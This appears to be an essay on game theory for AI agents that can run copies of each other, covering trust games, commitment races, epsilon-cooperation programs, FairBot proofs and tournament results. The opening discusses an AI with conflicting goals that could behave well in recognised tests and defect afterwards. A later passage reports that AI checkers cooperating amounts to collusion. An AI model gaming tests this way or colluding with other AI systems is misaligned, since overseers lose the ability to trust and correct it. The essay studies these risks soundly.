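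*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models in which an agent is deployed only if it behaves well in every test. Repeated testing leads even an agent with conflicting goals to behave well most or all of the time.

It is hard for Alice to make the rule believable. If the AI always cooperates, she can save money by skipping the tests, and if it defects once in four runs by bad luck, she may still want the deal. An automatic procedure that she cannot override would solve both problems. The AI must also be unable to recognise the tests, or it could cooperate in them and defect afterwards.

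### When hidden randomness helps

Hidden randomness destroyed trust in the simplest game, but it can also protect the simulated party. If Ann learns only that Ben will pick his password at random, she still has to guess it, so he can safely accept the business. The follow-up combines this idea with partial trust to construct a game in which both players are better off if Alice learns the AI's probabilities, but not if she learns its actual choices. The AI refuses to play if Alice can predict its exact choices, because she could then steal its password. If she learns only the probabilities, the password stays secret and the partial-trust equilibrium still holds.

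Hidden randomness also protects the picker in the guessing game, as it protects a random player in rock-paper-scissors. More generally, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation reveals only the other player's probabilities, because the simulator is already playing a best response to them and gains nothing by paying to see them. A language model agent in a purely competitive game therefore loses less by publishing its weights if it already plays the equilibrium probabilities and draws its moves from a source of randomness that a copy cannot reproduce.

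Learning the probabilities can also help when the players must agree on what to do together. In another example from the follow-up, Alice and an AI each choose project A, project B or neither. If they choose different projects, both get nothing, and a player that opts out gets 1. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which cooperation gives each 20, and defection gives Alice −99 and the AI 40. If Alice walks out at this stage, she gets 9 from project A or 10 from project B, but the AI gets −99.

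Without simulation, the AI would defect if Alice trusted it, so she would walk out. That would be so bad for the AI that it opts out from the start, and each of them gets only 1. With simulation, the AI can earn her trust by cooperating about 91 percent of the time. Alice slightly prefers project B, and the AI slightly prefers project A. When simulation costs 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which the AI chooses B nine times out of ten and A otherwise, and Alice nearly always simulates it to find out which. She earns 9 and the AI about 21.7.

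### Telling in advance whether simulation will help

The follow-up proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether learning the probabilities creates an equilibrium better than all existing ones. So no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, for their total payoff or for whichever of them gets less.

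The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a game. The problem is to decide whether a network with two sides contains *k* points on each side such that every point in one group is connected to every point in the other. If it does, the players can earn 1 each without simulation. Otherwise, they get nothing without simulation but could earn about 1 each with it. A quick way to tell whether simulation helps in this game would therefore also solve the network problem.

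When the simulator learns the action, the general question is also hard. But Kovařík and colleagues found that it becomes easy if simulation is cheap and the payoffs contain no exact ties or other coincidences. Each player then uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and an algorithm can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. A computer could do this almost instantly for two agents with a few hundred possible actions each, provided that both agents' payoffs for each combination of actions are already known.

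## Games in which the predicted side gains

In the trust game, both sides gained from simulation because Alice needed a reason to trust the AI. In other games, simulation benefits the simulated party but harms the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues give an example they call the commitment game. The row player is the simulator, and its payoffs are listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
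| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better by playing left whatever the row player does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against up, and 1 instead of 0 against down. The row player can work this out, so it chooses down and gets 2.

If the row player always simulates, its move depends on the column player's. When the column player chooses left, the row player now chooses down and the column player gets 1. When the column player chooses right, the row player chooses up and the column player gets 2. The column player therefore commits to right, and the row player gets 1. The row player could already predict its opponent before it had a copy. It does worse with the copy because the column player now knows that the row player will respond to whatever it chooses.

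This can happen even if simulation is voluntary. If simulating is free, the outcome in which the row player gets 1 becomes a second equilibrium. The original equilibrium also becomes fragile. If the column player might choose right by mistake, the row player does better to simulate, and then the column player does better to choose right on purpose. If someone pays the row player to simulate, only the new, worse equilibrium remains.

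The ability to simulate still hurts the row player if simulating reduces its payoff slightly. With a reduction of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while the column player chooses right 95 percent of the time. The row player gets 0.95 and the column player gets 2. The row player would be better off if it could show that it was unable to simulate, but that is hard to show when anyone can download the weights.

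Whether simulating Ann hurts Ben depends on what would have happened without it. If Ben always simulates Ann before they choose between the two cafés, she goes to her favourite, and he follows and gets 1. That is less than the 2 he would get if they usually met at his favourite, but more than the 2/3 he would average in the mixed equilibrium, where they often miss each other.

### A seller that fixes its agent's threshold

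The buyer that ran a copy of the seller to find the seller's reservation value can have the same problem. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer. A seller that expects the buyer to test a copy can instruct its agent to refuse anything below 99 and leave its true limit out of the prompt. The copy then rejects 98 and accepts 99, so the buyer's best offer is 99. The buyer has learned the agent's policy but not the seller's reservation value, and more tests would not help because the copy does not contain the true limit.

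If every seller with a limit below 99 does this, the buyer gains about 1 per deal, compared with 25 when it had no copy. The sellers gain an average of 49 instead of 12.5, so they have reason to publish their agents' weights and prompts instead of hiding them.

The threshold helps the seller only if the buyer looks at it and believes it. If the buyer offers 50 without looking, there is no deal and neither side gains. A buyer that suspects the owner will step in and accept 60 after the agent refuses may also hold out.

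### Writing nine against a perfect predictor

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a game in which a reputation for predicting the other player is enough to put a player at a disadvantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

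A human player cannot simulate the other player but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the predictor to foresee this. The predictor simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, because the predictor would get nothing no matter what it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0.

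The game comes from Vladimir Slepnev. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls it unsatisfactory that "increased predictive power can harm an agent." The rules themselves favour neither player, and any two numbers that add up to 10 are a Nash equilibrium, including 5 and 5.

The human can gain even if the predictor is imperfect. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers must add up to 3 or less, and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 always earns the human 1. Writing 2 earns 2 if the predictor foresees it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor foresees it with probability *p*, writing 2 earns the human 2*p* on average, which is more than 1 when *p* is above one half.

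As a commenter on the post pointed out, the human is a predictor too, since the human correctly foresees the 1. But the human needs to know only that the opponent predicts well and responds to what it predicts, while the predictor needs a detailed simulation and still ends up with less. Another commenter compared the human to a rock on the accelerator in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If the other driver sees the rock, they have to swerve to avoid a crash.

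### Agent simulates predictor

The game is a variant of an older problem called "Agent simulates predictor", which is a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box. It puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only the closed box, and leaves that box empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. The agent then chooses.

Usually the predictor is the more powerful of the two. Here, the agent has enough compute to run the predictor, while the predictor cannot run the agent in full and has to reason about how it makes decisions:

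1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent takes both in either case.
3. The predictor knows that the agent reasons this way. It does not need to run the agent to conclude that it will take both boxes.
4. The predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

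An agent that predictably took only the closed box would get $1 million. The agent that runs its predictor does worse because it treats the box's contents as settled and considers only what to do next. Its reasoning is correct given the contents, but the contents depended on how it would reason.

Philosophers disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. The disagreement matters less to someone who builds an agent before the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein explain that even causal decision theory recommends changing an agent in advance if the agent's later reasoning would cost it money in this way.

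### Choosing a policy before looking

One remedy is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, before observing anything. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher has the code of a wealthy trading AI and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if the AI is going to pay.

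Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing, so an AI that waits until then to decide will pay. The researcher therefore blackmails it. If an AI's policy is to refuse, the researcher can see this in its code and never releases the virus.

An AI that follows causal decision theory will see no reason to adopt the policy after the researcher has copied its code, because changing itself does not causally change the copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an AI might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. An owner should therefore settle such policies before the weights leave its control.

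Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that can run its predictor. The agent reasons for a short time, picks a policy, and only then uses the rest of its compute. If the first stage is short enough, the predictor can reproduce it and learn the policy. The best policy is then to take one box whatever the agent's later simulation of the predictor shows, and the predictor fills the box.

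Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose when the first stage should end. An agent that stops too early may pick a foolish policy, and one that stops too late already knows what it was supposed to ignore. Demski's example is to stop after the logarithm of the total number of steps, which is about 20 steps out of a million in base 2. The results hold only in the limit, as the agent's computing time grows.

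A buyer can use the same method against a seller that demands 99. Before running the copy, the buyer adopts a policy of never paying more than 50. The table shows both sides' gains when the seller's true limit is 30, with the buyer's gain first.

| | Seller accepts 50 or more | Seller refuses anything below 99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays whatever the copy requires** | 50, 20 | 1, 69 |
| **Buyer never pays more than 50** | 50, 20 | 0, 0 |

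The seller should accept 50 if it knows that the buyer will not pay more, and the buyer should pay 99 if it knows that the seller will not accept less. Each side therefore wants its policy to be fixed and known before the other chooses.

If the buyer and seller each choose a policy without seeing the other's, they may fail to trade. This seller does better by demanding 99 if it thinks the buyer will give in more than 20/69, or 29 percent, of the time. Suppose 60 percent of buyers give in and the other 40 percent never pay more than 50. The seller should demand 99, and 40 percent of its deals will fail even though both sides could have gained. Demski leaves open what happens when two agents that choose their policies early play each other, but expects the result to change a great deal if one chooses earlier than the other.

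### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

The buyer can also discourage high demands without ruling out a deal. Suppose it knows that the seller's true limit is 0, so that they have 100 to divide, and considers 50 each to be fair. If the copy insists on a higher price *t*, the buyer pays it with a probability just under 50/*t* and otherwise walks away. The seller then averages slightly less than 50 from demanding any price above 50, so it has no reason to do so.

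| Price the seller insists on | Probability of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 17 |
| 99 | 51% | 50 | 0.5 |

This policy works better than a strict limit when the seller also has a fixed policy. If the seller thinks 60 is fair and refuses to go lower, the two still trade five times out of six, whereas a buyer with a strict limit of 50 would never trade with that seller. The more their ideas of fairness differ, the more deals they lose.

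In the number game, the predictor could do the same by answering a 9 with a 1 slightly less than five-ninths of the time. The human would then average less than 5 by writing 9, and would do better to write 5. But this works only if the human knows the policy. A human who has heard only that the predictor is powerful will still write 9, and the predictor will lose its dollar almost half the time.

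The buyer ran a copy because it didn't know the seller's true limit, and the policy is less useful in that case. A seller with a limit of 30 gains 20 at a price of 50. If it demands 99 and the buyer pays 51 percent of the time, the seller gains about 35 on average. To discourage this seller from demanding 99, the buyer would have to pay less than 29 percent of the time. To discourage a seller with a limit of 49, it would have to pay less than 2 percent of the time. To discourage every seller with a limit below 50, the buyer has to refuse nearly all prices above 50. The buyer then gains 25 on average, the same as it would have gained without a copy.

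### Declining to look

If the problem comes from acting on what the copy shows, the buyer could choose not to use the copy. DiGiovanni includes this option in his 2026 model of bargaining between two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Each eventually commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf. Before that, each can think, make partial commitments (such as never to accept less than half), and open or close information channels. A channel might be a server both agents trust, where each can check what the other has committed to.

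Alice may want to close her channel if she has a program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand, but this helps him only if Alice learns of it and adapts. Keeping the channel closed until she has made her own commitment removes his reason to do so. But Bob may close his channel too. If Alice then commits to taking 50 percent and Bob to taking 70 percent, they cannot agree, and each does what it had planned for that case, which may be open conflict.

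DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) explains why the agents might not simply check the server before committing. Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob checked first, because a counterpart that checks first is probably willing to adapt. Checking protects Bob from conflict but may get him a worse deal.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Bob gets 30 if he looks. If he doesn't look and demands 50, he gets 50 if Alice's demand is compatible and 10 if they conflict. He should refuse to look if he thinks the chance of compatible demands is greater than one half. If that chance is 60%, he averages 34 by not looking, but the two agents conflict 40% of the time, even though each could have read the other's program.

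Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Alice then has a reason to demand more from programs of that kind. DiGiovanni also doubts that the two agents can rely on reasoning alike to settle on the same split, since agents with the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or have different evidence.

He therefore does not assume that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. Each would have to predict the other's program accurately, and each has a reason to avoid learning about that program. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he raises a related objection to choosing policies early. An agent that does so can avoid commitments that ignore obvious contingencies, but still has a reason to limit how much its decisions depend on the other agent's.

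DiGiovanni sees more promise in programs that can renegotiate. Such a program starts with ordinary demands and departs from them only if the counterpart would have made the same demands of a program that could not renegotiate. A counterpart that asks for more because renegotiation is possible therefore loses the chance to renegotiate. The two sides may still make incompatible demands, but they may be able to settle on something less damaging than a fight.

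### Races to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when each side tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. An agent can commit a year after its counterpart and still count as first, provided it has not learned of the counterpart's commitment and so is not influenced by it. An agent with a lot of compute may have to be especially careful, because the longer it thinks about its counterpart, the more likely it is to work out what the counterpart has committed to.

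Agents risk committing before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Because of this difference, they end up at war when they meet years later.

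The two definitions can conflict. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 hours on a supercomputer. The first can use at most 50 hours, the second can use all 100, and each hour is worth the same to either. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, or about 33 and 67 hours. If each AI has committed to the definition that favours it, together they demand 117 hours. This can happen without either AI being greedy or badly informed, since both definitions are respectable.

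A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligent AIs don't need to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before it simulates the other. To limit the damage if their demands add up to more than the whole, the post proposes graduated punishment. Suppose both sides claim 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys enough of the other's share to leave it with 49 percent, then destroys another half point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The same rule would leave both with 20 percent if each had claimed 60, and with nothing if each had claimed two thirds.

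Within days, the post's author found a flaw in the rule that may be fatal. An agent that follows the rule can do better by making an exception for opponents that committed to an extreme demand before they could know about the exception. Giving in to these opponents avoids a damaging fight and doesn't encourage such demands, because they did not take the exception into account. But if agents generally make this exception, an opponent that makes an extreme demand without considering how others will respond may win after all. The author now argues only that the rule could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

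## Two programs that run each other

In most of the cases so far, only one side ran the other. When each side runs the other, they can enter a regress in which neither reaches a decision.

### Copying without end

A program for the Prisoner's Dilemma can simulate how its opponent would play against it, then make the same move. It cooperates with programs that always cooperate and defects against programs that always defect, so a player facing it earns 3 by submitting the first kind and 1 by submitting the second. Unlike CliqueBot, it can cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own.

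If both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. No run ever ends, because each is waiting for the run it started to finish. Extra compute makes the chain longer but doesn't end it.

In AXRP's 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that copying works if the players submit their programs one after the other. If one player has already submitted the copying program, the other does best to submit one that simply cooperates. Copying becomes a problem when both players submit at the same time and each wants to see the other's move first.

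### Why two players cannot outguess each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two copying programs had a way to reach an answer, they could both cooperate or both defect, and each would have copied the other correctly. Odds and evens has no answer on which both programs could agree.

Suppose Evens runs Odds and plays the same side of the coin, while Odds runs Evens and plays the opposite side. If both predict correctly and Evens plays heads, Odds must play heads, because Evens matches it, and also tails, because Odds plays the opposite of Evens. The same contradiction arises if Evens plays tails. So at least one of them must fail to predict the other or fail to act on its prediction, however much compute they have.

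This applies to any contest in which one side wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid a match. For example, a guard choosing which door to watch and a thief choosing which door to try cannot both predict the other correctly. In games where the players' interests partly coincide, the programs can predict each other, but the chain of runs has to stop at some point.

### Cooperating with a small probability

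In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple way to stop two programs from running each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each run has probability ε of being the last. The last program to run cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on up to the real decision, so both programs always cooperate. The simulated runs act as the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

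The average number of runs, *N*, follows from the fact that every program in the chain is in the same position. With probability ε, it starts no run. Otherwise, it starts one, and the program in that run needs *N* more on average:

*N* = (1 − ε)(1 + *N*), so *N* = (1 − ε)/ε

That makes 9 runs if ε is 0.1 and 99 if it is 0.01.

A larger ε needs fewer runs but gives more away to an opponent that defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose a rival program cooperates with probability *q* when it faces the ε program. The ε program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the rival earns on average

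1 − *q* + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*

If ε is below 2/3, the rival's payoff rises with *q*, so the rival does best by cooperating every time and earning 3. If ε is above 2/3, the rival does best by defecting every time. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same threshold of 2/3 for these payoffs.

Random stopping also makes the programs for odds and evens halt, but neither can predict the other. If each plays heads outright with probability 0.01 and otherwise runs the other, Odds plays heads 50.0 percent of the time and Evens 50.5 percent. After about 99 nested runs, each wins half the rounds, no better than if they had tossed coins.

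### What one decision costs

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, gives the ε program in a few lines of Python and lists potentially long run times as a weakness. A computer can run such a short program 99 times in a fraction of a second. The runs take more compute if each program is a language model that reads what the copy of its opponent did and then works out a response.

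Suppose each run produces one reply of 2,000 tokens in 30 seconds. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million output tokens for its Large 4 model, so each reply would cost 0.42 cents. The runs cannot simply happen in parallel, because each program waits for the result of the run it started.

| ε | Average number of runs | Average cost | Average time | What a rival that always defects earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
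| 0.01 | 99 | 42 cents | 50 minutes | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.8 cents | 4.5 minutes | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 cents | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.2 cents | 15 seconds | 3 |

Each side has to run its own chain, and some chains are much longer than average. With ε at 0.01, about one decision in a hundred needs 459 runs or more, and 459 runs would take almost four hours.

Language models also make mistakes, and a long chain adds them up. Suppose that each model in the chain means to copy what it saw but does the opposite 1 percent of the time. The overall cooperation rate *c* then satisfies

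*c* = ε + (1 − ε)(0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*))

With ε at 0.5, the two models cooperate 99 percent of the time. With ε at 0.1, the rate is 92 percent, and with ε at 0.01 it falls to 67 percent, although neither model is designed to defect first. The only benefit of a very small ε is that the program loses less to opponents that always defect. Against them, it cooperates by mistake with probability ε, which lowers its payoff by 1 each time. For language models, a value between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore looks more sensible than 0.01.

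### Shortcuts

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, called it wasteful for two programs to go back and forth for so long only to arrive at cooperation. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a program could analyse its opponent before running it. If the analysis shows that the opponent is another ε program, the program can work out the result without running it. It can draw the length of the chain at random from the right distribution, take the action at the bottom and apply each program's reaction in turn. When every reaction is to copy, the result is always cooperation, so the program can skip these steps and cooperate at once.

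A simulator can measure how a neural network reacts, though nobody can read the reaction off its weights that easily. In a game with two actions, the simulator has to estimate four rates, which are how often each of the two models cooperates after seeing cooperation and how often it does so after seeing defection. Estimating each rate to within five percentage points takes at most 385 replies, so all four take at most 1,540 replies and cost about $6.50. The simulator can generate all the replies at the same time and then calculate the result of a chain of any length. With ε at 0.01, the measurement pays for itself after 16 decisions against the same opponent. If small errors add up over a long chain, the estimates would have to be more precise.

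### When one side can afford fewer runs

The two programs can use different values of ε. Oesterheld shows that cooperation is still an equilibrium if neither value is above 2/3 and at least one is above zero. One side can therefore always run the other, as long as the other sometimes cooperates without running the first. Any conclusion about a side with little compute is an inference from how the programs work, not a result from his paper.

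Suppose a small firm uses an ε of 0.5 and a large firm always simulates (an ε of 0). The small firm then needs two runs per decision on average, and the large firm needs three. If both used 0.5, each would need one. The small firm needs twice as many runs because running the large firm's program includes the runs which that program starts. A side with more compute can therefore increase the computation the other side needs by always simulating.

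The small firm may also have to run a model that takes much more compute than its own. A reply from Kimi K3 takes 13 times as much arithmetic as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. If the large firm uses Kimi K3 and the small firm uses the smaller model, the small firm's two runs are, on average, one of each model, which together take as much arithmetic as 14 replies from the small model. The large firm's three runs are one of its own model and two of the small one, which take as much as 15. The totals are almost the same, but the small firm does 14 times the arithmetic needed for its own reply, and the large firm only 1.2 times.

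A strict limit on the number of runs causes a different problem, because the small firm has to choose a move when it cuts off a chain. If both firms use an ε of 0.01 and the small firm stops after ten runs, it cuts off about 90 percent of chains. If it defects whenever this happens, most deals will fail, because the large firm will see the defection in its own simulation and defect as well. If it cooperates instead, the large firm can exploit this with a program that uses up the small firm's runs and then defects. The small firm does better if both sides agree on a larger ε. At 0.5, only about one chain in 2,000 has more than ten runs.

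If the small firm can't run the large firm's program, it has to choose without predicting the large firm's move, and the large firm does best to defect against a program that always cooperates. The small firm would then defect too, and both would earn 1. The large firm can avoid this by publishing, before the small firm submits its program, a program that copies the small firm's move. The small firm then cooperates and both earn 3. So the firm that can predict the other may gain from committing first to how it will use the prediction, provided the other can verify the commitment without running the model.

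### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.8 new runs, and the tenth level alone averages 357 runs. Cooper and colleagues show that the process then has at most a one in nine chance of ever stopping. If ε is above one half, the process does stop, but the programs act without simulating their opponents more than half the time.

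Each program could instead run one opponent picked at random. Cooper and colleagues found that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each player either gives everyone 1 or keeps 2 for itself. Any player that sees a defection defects too, which punishes everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

This approach fails when the punishment has to hit the right player. In another game, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8. Player 1 can only punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1 runs player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was reacting to a defection by player 3 in a further simulation.

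Their remedy uses a public list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, and ε is 0.1. Every program works as follows:

1. It looks for the first number below ε, here the third. If that had been the first number, the program would have acted without running anything.
2. It runs all three programs, including itself, on a list that starts at 0.04. Each of these copies acts at once, which gives the first round of an imagined repeated game.
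3. It runs all three on a list that starts at 0.35. These copies look back at the first round before they act, which gives the second round.
4. It responds to what everyone did in the two rounds.

Because all the copies in a round read the same list, they stop at the same point, and the simulations no longer multiply without end. The programs can also detect which player defected first. Cooper and colleagues note that this is roughly equivalent to joint simulation, but doesn't need a single device to run all the players together.

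Many of the runs are still duplicates. If the number below ε comes after nine others, which is the average for an ε of 0.1, three programs that repeat every run need 262,143 runs, of which only 27 are different. Storing each result for reuse therefore saves almost all the work. With one 2,000-token reply per run, a decision costs 11 cents with storage and about $1,100 without.

With the public list, simulation can sustain any feasible result that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Programs that compare code can achieve no more than this in a program game, and simulation doesn't require the players' code to match. The players do have to use the same list and the same ε to get exactly the intended result. In the AXRP interview, Filan doubted that independent programmers would settle on the same one of the many public sources of random numbers. Oesterheld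 replied that the method is partly robust, since the programs still halt when their values of ε differ slightly.

The players must also accept punishment for using their own random numbers, which would make their moves unpredictable. Oesterheld notes that even a password would have to come from the public list, and only the threat of punishment would keep the other players from using that password.

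### What private random numbers rule out

Without a public list, each program can draw its own list and pass it to the copies it runs. It then learns only what the others might do, because the real programs use different lists. Cooper and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by using separate lists in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the game where player 1 can only move money between the others.

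Their counterexample has three pirates sharing 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time, based on a private draw. The other two pirates each see a defection in at most three quarters of their simulations, independently of each other. If each hires a lawyer when it sees a defection, both hire one at the same time in only 56 percent of cases. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get from honest cooperation. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

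Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on running each other cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers, although programs that compare code can. Exactly which results simulation can reach in this setting is an open question.

A player can sometimes do better by running the other's program several times. Suppose Ann can keep $3 or send it to Ben. The money doubles on the way, and Ben can return $4 or keep all $6. If both use the ε method with private lists, they cannot sustain an honest exchange. But Ben doesn't need to simulate Ann, so he can submit a program that returns the $4. Ann's program runs his twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the $3 only if his program returns the $4 both times.

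If Ann ran Ben's program twice and it kept everything with probability *g* each time, he would average (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*), which is highest at *g* = 0. If she ran it only once, he would do best to keep everything a quarter of the time. Ann can run his program without causing a regress because it starts no runs of its own.

### Proofs instead of runs

Programs that search for proofs avoid the regress without random stopping. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem: if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, both would find one and cooperate, so it would be true. The system can prove this about the two programs, so it can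 also prove that they cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and five co-authors, 2014) developed this approach for programs that can search forever, and Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots also cooperate if they search only proofs up to a sufficient length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) matches such a FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, and gives a computer-checked proof that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Oesterheld showed that a FairBot also cooperates with the ε program, so two players who choose different methods can still reach a deal.

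Both methods assume that a program has its opponent's full code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only stable results are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This can happen when players can test each other's programs only on certain inputs, and so learn nothing about how they behave on the rest. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other cooperated more. The researchers see this as a danger where AI systems are supposed to check one another, because cooperation there would be collusion.

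### Tournaments with a time limit

Programmers have tested such programs in tournaments. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes one organised by Alex Mennen, with 21 entries and a limit of ten seconds per program. The top three programs ignored their opponent's code and played at random, and the winner defected about 80 percent of the time.

Each pair of programs met only once, so chance played a large part. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the original winner came third on average, and a program that had tied for seventh came first. That program cooperated with programs that always cooperate, but against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score 0, while the stalling program still got 1 for defecting. Several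 entries that simulated their opponents used timers to stop slow simulations and defect.

The program in second place after the reruns was meant to copy its opponent's simulated move. It had an extra check to catch opponents that didn't simulate properly, and in practice the program always defected. Its author had expected more programs like it and more mutual cooperation.

Simulation did poorly here partly because many opponents were simple. An ε program earns 3 from an opponent that always cooperates, although it could earn 4 by defecting. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30 percent of programs in such tournaments do nothing useful, and agreed that a contestant should try to exploit them. He was less sure that this is wise against an experienced opponent. A program that seems to cooperate with everyone may be a test, and another program may be simulating how its opponent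 treats that program.

Tournament prizes can also give contestants a reason to make their rivals time out. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, tournaments usually reward contestants by rank instead of paying them for each point they earn. Taking a point from a rival then helps almost as much as earning one. A firm that wants the best price doesn't have this reason to make its counterpart time out.

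Filan entered a later tournament on the forecasting site Manifold, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and were disqualified if their code took too long to run. He found that simple searches for telltale text in the opponent's code were better than nothing. Each entrant could submit three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

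### How well language models predict programs

A language model can also read a program and predict what it will do without running it. This avoids the regress and the risk that the opponent stalls, but the prediction may be wrong. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how often such predictions are wrong.

The researchers took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models were following the code's logic, they removed all comments and replaced the programs' names in one version of the test. In another, they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. The table shows the share of correct answers.

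| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, answer after reasoning | All names replaced, answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 59.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini, which always reasons first | | 87.6% | 84.2% |

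Reasoning helped the weaker models most. With reasoning, the larger Qwen model was only nine percentage points better than one a tenth of its size. As a group, the models were significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at working with code.

The accuracy needed depends on the game. In Alice's trust game, cooperation broke down when more than one prediction in seven was wrong. An error rate of about one in eight, like o4-mini's, would just preserve cooperation if the model erred equally often on programs that cooperate and programs that defect. The smaller Qwen model, with one error in four, would not be accurate enough. But the researchers found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, which takes almost no compute. Running a short program that is sure to halt takes less compute and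 is more reliable than asking a language model to read it.

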